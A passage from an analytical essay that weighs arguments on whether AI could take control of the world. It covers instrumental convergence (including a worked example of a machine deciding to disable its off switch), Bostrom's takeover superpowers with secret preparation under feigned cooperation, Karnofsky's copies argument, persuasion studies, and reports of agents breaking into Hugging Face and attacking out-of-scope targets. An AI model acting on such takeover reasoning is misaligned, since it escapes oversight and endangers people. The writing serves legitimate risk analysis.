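- a usable model of the world, good enough to predict roughly what its actions will lead to
- a way of selecting actions by their results
- means to act, such as money, equipment or people who follow its instructions
- persistence, so that it keeps going when people resist and tries something else when one method fails

A thermostat has most of these in a small way. It switches a boiler on or off according to the temperature, and it keeps regulating the temperature when somebody opens a window. But its model of the world is a single number, so anyone could easily fool it by putting a warm lamp next to it.

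The fungus *Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* is a more striking case because it controls an animal, the carpenter ant of tropical forests. An infected ant leaves its nest, climbs a plant and bites into the underside of a leaf, typically about 25 centimetres above the ground in one forest in Thailand, where the temperature and humidity suit the fungus. The ant dies there, and the fungus grows a stalk out of its head and drops spores on the forest floor. In 2017, researchers who reconstructed infected ants in three dimensions found fungal cells throughout the ants' muscles but none inside their brains. The fungus has no brain, so it can't want anything or know what an ant is.

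So one organism can steer another without having a mind. Natural selection produced the fungi's control over ants, because fungi whose chemicals put ants in better places left more spores. It had a long time to do this, since a fossil leaf from about 48 million years ago has what look like the same bite marks.

The fungus's control is also extremely narrow. When researchers infected ant species that it doesn't normally use, it killed them without making them climb and bite. Ants can't invent a fungicide, but people look for countermeasures, so anything that controlled them would have to come up with new actions within days or hours, far faster than natural selection could. That would require something that serves the same purpose as foresight, although whether any mind could foresee what a whole society will do is a separate question.

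### Why people expect machines to resemble them

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that people are bad at imagining minds unlike their own. Humans evolved among other humans and often predict one another by asking what they would do in the other person's place. This works because nearly all human brains share one basic design. It fails for anything with a different design, and people may not notice because the method still gives them an answer.

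Yudkowsky pictured all possible minds as a vast space in which human minds occupy a tiny dot. If he is right, the question "What will AIs want?" has no single answer. Depending on how people build it, an AI might be kind, hostile or concerned with something no person has thought of.

He has also written about an experiment in which a process with no mind produced a solution that few people would have suggested. In the 1970s, the biologist Michael Wade kept flour beetles in many separate populations and repeatedly bred from the smallest populations. Part of the result was that the beetles ate more of one another's eggs and larvae, whereas someone who imagined being a beetle might have expected them to have fewer young.

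The opposite mistake is to picture AI as a simple machine that blindly follows its instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares reject both pictures in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book. They expect a new kind of entity that is much more likely to be indifferent to people than to hate them, and that might kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else.

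Yudkowsky's picture of the space of possible minds is a good reminder that an intelligent machine need not think like a person. But we can't use it to predict which minds people are likely to build. Even if almost every possible mind were alien, that wouldn't matter much if developers only ever built human-like ones.

### Goals without human motives

Bostrom's 2012 article "The Superintelligent Will" gives the standard argument for the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on a beach and making as many paperclips as possible.

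The thesis depends on two premises:

1. Intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
2. An agent can have this skill without its knowledge forcing any particular final goal on it.

The second premise is close to David Hume's view that reason alone can't motivate anyone. A philosopher who thinks that moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them would reject Hume's view. Bostrom answers that the thesis could hold even if that philosopher is right, because a machine might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty lets moral truths motivate it. That seems right, since people already build programs that plan well and have no moral sense. But the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so someone could accept it and still expect the machines people actually build to have decent goals.

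The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that advanced AI systems with very different goals would behave alike in some respects unless their designers prevented it. Even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, since it can't play while it is off, and would try to acquire resources, since more computing power would help it play better. Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis. He listed means that would serve almost any goal, including staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources.

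This argument depends on more premises than its examples suggest. The machine must have goals about the future, choose actions by how well they serve those goals, and understand that losing power or resources would make the goals harder to achieve. Resisting people must also be worth the risk.

Suppose a machine's only goal is to finish a ten-day calculation, and each day there is a 2% chance that somebody switches it off for unrelated reasons. If it does nothing, its chance of finishing is 0.98^10, or about 82%. It could disable the switch at the start, but there is a 30% chance that people would notice and shut it down at once. That leaves a 70% chance of finishing, so it does better to leave the switch alone.

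If the calculation takes a hundred days, the machine's chance of finishing falls to 0.98^100, or about 13%. Disabling the switch still gives it a 70% chance, so it should now disable it, even though it isn't afraid of death in either case.

So the argument is most convincing for machines with long-term goals and weak supervision. It is weak for a system that gets one short task and then stops, or one that also gives high priority to not deceiving its owners. A machine that tries to stay switched on won't necessarily try to rule the world. It needs control only if people would otherwise keep interfering, or if its goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, has no natural stopping point.

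### Can a machine without real motives take control?

Reviewing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the *New York Review of Books* in October 2014, the philosopher John Searle argued that computers rising up by themselves are not a real danger, because they have no intelligence, motives or agency of their own. In his view, they shuffle symbols according to rules, and people interpret the results as chess or arithmetic. He held that a machine would need real desires to turn against humanity, and that nothing can have real desires without consciousness.

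Searle's best-known argument for this view is a thought experiment from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers that look like a native speaker's, without understanding the questions or the answers. Searle thought that a computer running a program is in the same position.

Suppose Searle is right that the man in the Chinese room doesn't understand the answers he gives. If the people outside asked how to take over a bank and the answers were excellent, they could follow them and take control of the bank even though nobody in the room understood the plan. Similarly, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, whether or not it was "really" playing. Whether a machine has real motives matters for deciding whether to blame it or whether its success would be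 good for the machine itself, but it makes no difference to the people trying to stop it.

Searle's argument is stronger as a claim about where a machine's apparent goals come from. If a machine has no goals of its own, perhaps it can only serve the purposes of the people who design and use it, and those people are the real danger. That is roughly true of a hand-written program, but training can produce behaviour that the developers didn't choose. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face, even if the agents' apparent interest in how an automated scorer worked was a motive only in Searle's "as if" sense.

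### Is the will to dominate a human trait?

The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts that machines can be intelligent, but he thinks people who fear a takeover are projecting a male primate's psychology onto them. In a 2015 essay, he argued that intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching goals, and that the goals come from somewhere else. Humans compete for status and power because natural selection rewarded their ancestors for it. An engineer has no reason to build that urge into a machine, and many highly intelligent people have little of it.

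Yudkowsky made much the same point years earlier in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which includes a section called "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait". Pinker's claim that intelligence doesn't come with a desire to conquer is also close to the orthogonality thesis. The two sides disagree instead about instrumental convergence. In the example of the hundred-day calculation, the machine disabled its switch without any urge to dominate, so removing such urges wouldn't be enough to make it safe.

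Pinker answered this kind of example in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He finds it incoherent to imagine a machine brilliant enough to take over the world but foolish enough to turn everything into paperclips because it misunderstood an instruction. He thinks that weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, and that engineers would test such a machine before giving it control of anything important.

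Pinker is right that stories about a disastrous misunderstanding are hard to believe, and today's language models usually grasp what people mean. But a machine could understand its instructions perfectly and still not care about them, just as a swindler knows exactly what his victim would want and robs him anyway. Pinker's trust in testing is reasonable for most products, though tests can be dangerous too, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

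Training on human writing creates another problem for Pinker's argument. A language model can learn what a desire for power looks like without anyone programming that desire into it, because its training data include many descriptions of ambitious politicians, jealous colleagues and conquering armies. The model might learn to imitate them. The data also describe people who gave up power willingly, and developers try to train models to behave more like those people.

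### Does the argument use two kinds of intelligence?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a more technical objection in "Existential risk from AI and orthogonality" (2022). They think the usual argument that AI could take over uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its supporters claim that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, meaning general intelligence of the kind people have, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. But they also claim that intelligence can be combined with any goal, and there they mean only instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goal one already has.

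If the two premises use different senses of "intelligence", the conclusion doesn't follow. If they use the same sense, Müller and Cannon think at least one premise is false. A machine with general intelligence could reconsider a pointless goal, so general intelligence wouldn't be compatible with every goal. A machine with only instrumental intelligence would stay within its task, and we have no reason to expect it to surpass people at everything.

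For example, suppose a machine's goal is to win a chess match. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the board and notice that it could bribe its opponent. But a machine able to think that broadly could presumably also notice that winning chess matches isn't very important. Müller and Cannon's argument suggests that it would be odd for a machine to think of the bribe without ever noticing that its goal is unimportant.

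The machine might well have both thoughts and still bribe its opponent. An agent that reconsiders a goal has to judge it by some standard, and at the start it has only its own standards. A mother offered a pill that would make her stop loving her children could consider taking it, but she would almost certainly refuse, because she would judge the pill by the love she has now. A machine could likewise write a persuasive essay on why paperclips don't matter and then go back to making them. So one sense of intelligence, a broad skill at predicting and planning that includes thinking about oneself, seems enough for both premises.

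But people do sometimes change their deepest goals by thinking about them, as when they lose their faith or leave a career they had wanted since childhood. This seems to happen most easily when their values already conflict, and the values of a trained AI may well conflict too. Müller and Cannon are therefore right that we can't assume a reflective machine would keep a strange goal forever, but its new goal might be no better for us. They accept that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

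### Persuading people without resembling them

A machine without an army could get people to act for it by persuading them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AI against several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the main experiments, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then had a typed conversation, usually about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI that argued for the policy, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The researchers compared the change in agreement with the change after a chat with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

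| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's advantage over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Many later returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After this coaching, the AI still had a 4.1-point advantage. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of debaters.

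Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write short messages at human speed. Normally it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With these limits, the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants rated the slower version 7.5 points more human-like, even though it was less persuasive.

The faster version made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the slower one, and each group's average number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasion. Seeming less human didn't make the faster version persuasive. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants seemed largely unable to recognise when a partner's claims were false.

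This is strong evidence that a persuader doesn't have to resemble people, at least in typed conversation. It is less direct evidence about how well a persuader has to understand them, which the experiments didn't measure. The AI did have to follow what each person wrote and choose relevant facts, so it needed some model of the conversation. Deception takes more, because a liar trying to convince a guard that a corridor is empty has to keep track of what the guard has already seen and heard. The liar could do that without sharing any of the guard's feelings.

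Persuading people is also much weaker than controlling them. The participants were paid to take part, and they were talking to strangers. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, professional canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI about 21 pence more, which is still a very small sacrifice. The effects also faded. When researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, usually ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. To have lasting influence, an AI would probably have to keep talking to people, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

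According to Koçak and colleagues, LeCun argues that an AI trying to persuade somebody will have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as intelligent and will block manipulation as a filter blocks spam. This could help with false claims, since an assistant can check facts much faster than a person. But many people already ask an assistant for its opinion, and the assistant wouldn't protect them from the company that supplies it or from an AI that controls that company's systems.

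### How unlike people are today's systems?

Yudkowsky drew his map of possible minds before anyone had built a large language model. These models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they might end up closer to the human dot than he expected. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found one structural similarity between the human mind and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company's own model.

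Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude for something like the "global workspace" that one theory of consciousness describes. According to the theory, most of the brain's work happens in specialised processes outside awareness, and people become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace, where all the other processes can use it. The researchers searched Claude for internal patterns that make it more likely to say a particular word, now or later, across a wide range of texts. They call these patterns the J-space.

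The J-space does more than prepare words. When the researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 and then 7 appeared in its J-space, though not in the sentence. In another test, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French but continued it in Spanish. When the researchers suppressed its J-space, Claude could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. People similarly do many familiar things without conscious thought and need it mainly for unfamiliar problems.

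The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they conclude that Claude has many of the ingredients that would point to some degree of consciousness if consciousness is a kind of information processing. They also list large differences from humans. Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, and it does little unless somebody gives it something to process. They think it probably has no sense of being the same self over time.

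According to global workspace theory, being conscious of something means having it in the workspace. If that is right and every system that can plan flexibly needs a workspace, then any machine able to control people would be conscious in this sense. But Gurnee and colleagues' finding comes from one family of models, and other designs might manage without a workspace. Many philosophers would also deny that a workspace is enough for experience, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that. Claude's fluent talk about its inner life doesn't settle the matter. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) argue that we have less reason to believe signs of consciousness in a system that people designed to imitate them.

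A model that sounds human may not think as a person would. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how an earlier Claude model added 36 and 59. It estimated the sum, worked out the last digit separately and combined the two results. When they asked how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, puts more weight on the differences between AI and human minds. *An Alien Mind* describes AI as "grown more than designed" and says its intelligence isn't directly comparable to a person's, even though it can simulate facets of human behaviour. He thinks we can't assume AI will apply human principles as people would, because it comes from a different process. For example, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people even while breaking into Hugging Face. A person who took that rule seriously would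 usually have seen that the break-in was wrong too.

These accounts are compatible because a system can learn human concepts and still apply them in ways that no person would. Pachocki also says that an AI can become very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. On that view, the workspace found in Claude has little bearing on whether a system like it could control people.

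A human-like mind may make more difference to whether people can control the system. Because the J-space consists of patterns linked to words, researchers can partly read it. In safety tests, they found words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" there when Claude's answers didn't mention them. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared, which suggests that Claude had recognised it was in a test. When the researchers removed those patterns, Claude sometimes behaved worse. A machine with no human-like concepts would be much harder to check this way. Pachocki warns that another method, reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, is already becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything down.

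## Would superior intelligence be enough to control the world?

Working out how to do something is different from being able to do it. The best chess programs can beat anyone alive, but they can't stop their owners from switching off the computer. To rule the world, a machine would have to use its intelligence to gain power over money, equipment, territory and people. Some writers expect that a machine with a large enough advantage in ability would gain that power. Others think power depends mostly on things that intelligence can't replace.

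### What the machine would have to be better at

Bostrom named six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control. *Superintelligence 8*, from the reading group on his book, lists them:

- intelligence amplification, for improving itself
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for taking over computers, money and infrastructure
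- technology research, for creating weapons and surveillance
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the takeover

An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world. A program that hacks better than any human team doesn't qualify if the world's security experts, with programs of their own, can keep it out. The AI wouldn't need all six superpowers at the start, because if it were good enough at AI research, it could give itself the others. In Bostrom's outline, it would then prepare in secret while pretending to be cooperative, and act openly only when its plan was ready.

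By this definition, an AI with all six superpowers would almost certainly win, since it could out-plan, out-hack and out-produce everybody else put together. The claim that greater intelligence would bring those superpowers needs an argument. One participant in the reading group worried about an AI that traded shares so well that it gathered much of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would sooner close the stock markets, or make traders turn up in person and sign on paper. This is a good reply because shares are only claims that other people agree to honour. But people would have to notice in time and agree on what to do, and an AI that expected this might keep its gains well below the level that would alarm them.

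Bostrom's main precedent is that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, objects that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. A superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no control. A participant in the reading group added that human brains can't explain the huge growth in human capabilities over the last 20,000 years, though someone else pointed out that people had already spread across the planet by then, which chimpanzees never did. An AI could quickly learn what people have recorded since, but it would still have to get hold of their tools.

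Davis accused Bostrom of assuming that intelligence brings "virtual omnipotence". MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that an AI wouldn't need omnipotence, since human power is limited in many ways yet is more than enough to defeat chimpanzees. MIRI also argued that a machine could be much further ahead of people than an elephant is ahead of a mouse. At the speed Vinge imagined for his prisoner, a machine could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. MIRI compared this to sending somebody a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted, which might let them dominate that world.

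The time traveller, however, would bring equipment and the results of a thousand years of experiments. The machine would have done 115 years of thinking in an hour, but it would have had only that hour to test anything.

### Winning by numbers

The case for a takeover doesn't have to rest on genius. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs no more capable than people could defeat humanity:

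1. Developing a human-level AI takes far more computing power than running it.
2. Its developer could therefore use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year.
3. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run, until there were billions of them.
4. If they worked together against people, humanity would face an opponent with comparable numbers and resources.

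Several hundred million is over a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Chan and colleagues' more recent estimate for OpenAI is lower, at about 20 million automated researchers, but either number is large enough for the argument.

Karnofsky answers the objection that AIs have no bodies by imagining a planet of skilled people who attack civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them because they could make money, recruit allies on Earth and operate machines from a distance. But unlike those people, who would have their own power stations, the AIs would run on computers that humans own, supply with electricity and can switch off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder. He expects the AIs to look for property where they could operate safely, perhaps through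 human allies, and to expand there until other people hesitated to attack, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

Karnofsky also doubts that a balance of power would help. If many companies and governments have AI, they can check one another only as long as their AIs don't join forces. Warning signs might not help either, because people in revolutions often go quickly from grumbling to fighting once they see a chance of winning. These answers are reasonable if the AIs are willing to cooperate against humanity, which Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument. Without that assumption, most of the several hundred million AIs would just be doing their jobs, and many could help catch the few that misbehave.

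Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story of an AI takeover in the middle part of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a fictional company called Galvanic develops an AI called Sable, which escapes human control and eventually wipes out humanity with an engineered disease. According to AI in Context's notes for a video version, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book gives Sable several abilities that the best models lacked but might plausibly gain within a few years. For example, Sable reasons in raw numbers instead of words, so people can't read its reasoning.

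According to a review of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story only as an example, since nobody can know how a disaster would happen. The story is useful for showing how separate steps might fit together, but it doesn't show how likely they are. As with the five links of the whole prediction, each step can be likely while the full sequence is not. An AI would be more likely to succeed if it could change its plan when a step failed, and less likely if its first failure alerted everybody.

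The same review quotes the book's parable about gods who compete by designing species. The god of redwoods mocks the god of early humans, arguing that nobody can think their way into orbit and that no ape's metabolism makes rocket fuel. The parable is a good answer to people who judge a mind by the body it starts with. But humans took a very long time to reach orbit. They needed mines and refineries, and some of their rockets blew up on the launch pad. The story therefore supports the view that intelligence can eventually get hold of almost any tool, but gives no reason to expect this to happen quickly.

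### One scale of intelligence or many?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that the idea of a machine "smarter than humans" is confused, because intelligence has many dimensions and can't be ranked on a single scale from mice through people to gods. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expects machines to surpass people in many dimensions, but he doesn't expect one machine to surpass them in all. He reasons that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. He points out that after two hundred years of industry, machines as a class beat people at every physical feat, yet no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does.

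Kelly is right that intelligence isn't a single quantity. MIRI agrees, but says Bostrom's argument would work just as well if intelligence were many separate abilities. A squirrel's memory for acorns doesn't help it resist people, but other abilities would matter in a conflict with them, such as planning, hacking, designing weapons and persuading. A machine would have to be better than people only at those.

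His comparison with industrial machines also supports the opposing argument. An army can use aeroplanes, excavators and ambulances instead of one vehicle that can fly, dig and carry stretchers. Similarly, an AI with broad but mediocre skills could use specialised programs for tasks it does poorly, provided it had access to them and they could work together.

One of Kelly's arguments is out of date. In 2017 he found no evidence that AI's performance, as opposed to the resources put into it, was growing exponentially. Chan and colleagues report that in 2023 the best systems could complete only seconds-long tasks in AI research, but that they now complete tasks that take human experts hours or days. This progress makes it harder to believe that machines will stay a collection of narrow specialists, though it doesn't show that intelligence in general is exploding.

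### What thinking can't speed up

Kelly's best point is about "thinkism", his name for the belief that progress is slow only because people aren't intelligent enough. Nobody can discover how cells age just by reading every published paper and thinking hard, because many of the necessary facts aren't in the papers. Somebody has to do the experiments, and greater intelligence doesn't make cells divide faster. Computer simulations help, but Kelly argues that they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and somebody then has to check against reality that the omission didn't matter.

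MIRI concedes, as Yudkowsky did, that waiting for equipment such as a particle accelerator might limit an AI's progress more than its thinking speed does. Chan and colleagues similarly say that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, regulation and supply chains for special materials take time. A more intelligent scientist could still get by with fewer experiments, as the better agents in Luuk's simulation did, and could run more of them at once. If a project needs twenty experiments in a row, each lasting a month, and better planning cuts the number to five, the project takes five months instead of twenty, though planning can't cut it below the month that one experiment takes.

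Physical work sets another limit. If the world had 100,000 robots able to do any manual job, their number would have to double about 15 times to match the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. That would take about 15 years if the number doubled every year, or seven to eight years if it doubled every six months. The starting number and doubling times are invented, but starting with ten times as many robots would save only about three doublings.

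Computers also need people to keep them running. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that few if any robots can repair overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. One of its readers replied that this would soon change, and suggested banning such robots so that computers would continue to need us. An AI that killed or alienated the people who maintain the electricity grid would endanger its own power supply. It would also need replacement chips, which come from a supply chain that runs through many countries.

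A patient machine could wait out most of these limits. Experiments eventually finish, and people are already building robots and factories because they expect to make money from them. Karnofsky expects the same motive to lead humans to do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful. But waiting would end the machine's dependence on human labour only if machines learned to do that work. Until then, it could rule through the people who maintain it but would still need them.

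Waiting is risky too. Developers often replace their best models within a year, so a machine with a ten-year plan would have to survive its own replacement or be sure that its successors shared its aims. Each year also gives people another chance to notice the plan and other AIs more time to catch up. Waiting makes sense only if the machine's position improves faster than that of those who might stop it.

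### Who decides how much power AI gets?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Electric motors did little for most factories until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses will be slowest to adopt AI where mistakes could do serious harm, which will give people time to choose how much power it gets. For example, a bank can let an AI prepare payments but not send them. It can also set spending limits, keep records and install an automatic cut-off.

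Amadori and colleagues place such views in a broad "replacement doctrine". Its supporters disagree about how many jobs AI will take over, but they don't expect AI to produce military technology that lets one actor defeat everyone else, or to bring down the existing economic and political order.

This is a strong objection to the idea that a clever program automatically acquires power. Solving a hard equation doesn't give a machine a bank account. But institutions don't all decide in the same way. If ninety-nine banks keep a person in charge of payments and the hundredth doesn't, the AI still has a bank to work with. Competition also puts pressure on the cautious banks to follow, as Kulveit and colleagues argue about companies in general. And an AI may gain access that nobody decided to give it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply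 that OpenAI then contained the agents. Their argument therefore holds as long as people can see what AI systems are doing and take back the power they have given away.

LeCun makes a related argument from history. According to Koçak and colleagues, he believes that every technological breakthrough starts a contest in which countermeasures always emerge. Countermeasures often do emerge, but not always in time. Chan and colleagues expect defence to keep pace with attack in largely digital fields such as cyber security, where both can move at the speed of AI. They are less hopeful about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person.

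Davis suggests the simpler countermeasure of giving every intelligent machine an off switch that it can't reach, and having ordinary, well-understood programs run the power grid and nuclear weapons. Both are sensible precautions, but the switch works best for a robot, which is in one place. It is less useful against software that has copied itself elsewhere, or against a system that a whole economy depends on, since switching that system off might do more harm than most officials would accept.

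### Ruling without foresight

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that the obstacle is mathematical. They describe brains and societies as complex systems whose parts and patterns of interaction keep changing, so a model built from past data is always somewhat out of date. They argue that no computer can therefore model a mind or a society well enough to predict what it will do, and conclude that machines can never have human-level general intelligence or rule the world.

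They are certainly right that some systems resist prediction however clever the forecaster is. Suppose a forecast starts with an error e, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches E. The forecast is then good for

T = 2 log₂(E/e) days

Measuring a thousand times more accurately divides e by 1,000, which adds 2 log₂(1,000), or about 20, days to the forecast. Measuring a million times more accurately adds about 40. To see a whole extra year ahead, the forecaster would need measurements about 10^55 times as accurate. A superintelligence would face the same limit, because the system itself amplifies the errors, however good the reasoning about it. Weather behaves roughly like this. Societies may be more predictable in some ways, since next year's number of ten-year-olds is easy to estimate. They may be less predictable in others, since people react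 to forecasts about themselves.

But Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion doesn't follow from this. Roman emperors ruled for centuries without any model that could predict what their subjects would do. A machine also doesn't necessarily need an exact model of a process to do something useful with it. Landgrebe and Smith argued in the same book that machines would never master human language, but language models now hold long conversations even though nobody has written equations that describe a conversation.

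A ruler that watches what happens and corrects errors needs much less foresight. Suppose an error doubles every two days, which means it grows by a factor of about 1.41 each day. If the ruler checks every day and removes half of the error, what remains is 1.41 × 0.5, or about 0.71 times the previous day's error. The error shrinks even though the ruler can't see a month ahead. Removing about 30% of the error each day would be enough to stop it from growing.

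To remove even 30%, the ruler must be able to carry out its decisions. Few governments have watched their citizens more closely than East Germany's, whose secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees and more than 170,000 informants in a country of 16 million people. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the government. The security forces didn't fire, and within a month the Berlin Wall was open. The government had plenty of information but had lost the ability, or the will, to act on it.

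A ruler can learn from feedback only if it survives its mistakes. If it misjudges a protest, it can try something else the next day, but if it wrongly concludes a nuclear attack has begun, it may not get another chance. A machine would therefore need foresight most in sudden, irreversible crises, where reliable forecasts are also hardest to make.

### Power over computers and power over everything else

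The clearest recent evidence of AI turning ability into power comes from cyber security. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on simulated attacks by two OpenAI models. According to The Next Web, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assigned task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off its cyber safeguards for Astra's test, so the 29.2% figure is better evidence of what the model can do than of what the public version would do.

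A 70% failure rate is less reassuring than it sounds, because a program can easily try again. If ten attempts were independent, an attacker with a 29.2% success rate would succeed at least once about 97% of the time, compared with about 48% for an attacker with a 6.3% rate. In practice, attempts are seldom independent, since the weakness that makes one fail often makes the next fail too, and defenders may respond after the first. Still, the gap between these two models from the same company is large.

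These rates don't measure power in general. In a computer network, an AI can observe, act and see the result within seconds, and if it succeeds, it can gain more computers to run on. Physical mistakes take longer to correct, because a robot that drops a part has to pick it up before trying again. Control over institutions is even harder to test, because nobody can build a simulated ministry whose officials would respond as real ones would to an AI that tried to command them. The best evidence about influence over people is that AI can out-argue skilled human persuaders in a short conversation, but most of the effect wears off.

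Power over computers can still give someone considerable power over the physical world, because computers control bank transfers, factories and electricity. That power is easier to use to disrupt a society than to govern it. Someone who shuts down a city's water supply can threaten its inhabitants, but to govern the city they have to keep the water running, settle disputes and get people to follow instructions every day. The present evidence that AI could do serious damage through computer networks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it could govern.

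### What "nearly omnipotent" could mean

At most, a nearly omnipotent machine could eventually bring about most of the physically possible things it wanted, and nobody could stop it. It would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to be built. It couldn't send a signal faster than light. It also couldn't know a year ahead whether it would rain on a particular afternoon, unless it could control the weather.

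Once a machine had no opponents left, it might not need to be especially intelligent. Bostrom defines a threshold of ability above which a patient and careful singleton could take over much of the universe within its reach, and he thinks human intelligence would be enough. But he assumes the singleton has no enemies, so his argument is little help in working out how a machine could win control in the first place.

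Controlling humanity would take much less than near omnipotence. The machine would have to detect serious resistance early enough, defeat it, and keep its own computers supplied and repaired. Greater intelligence would help with all of this, but even a machine that could outwit every government on Earth would need either robots that could do the maintenance or many people who kept doing it.
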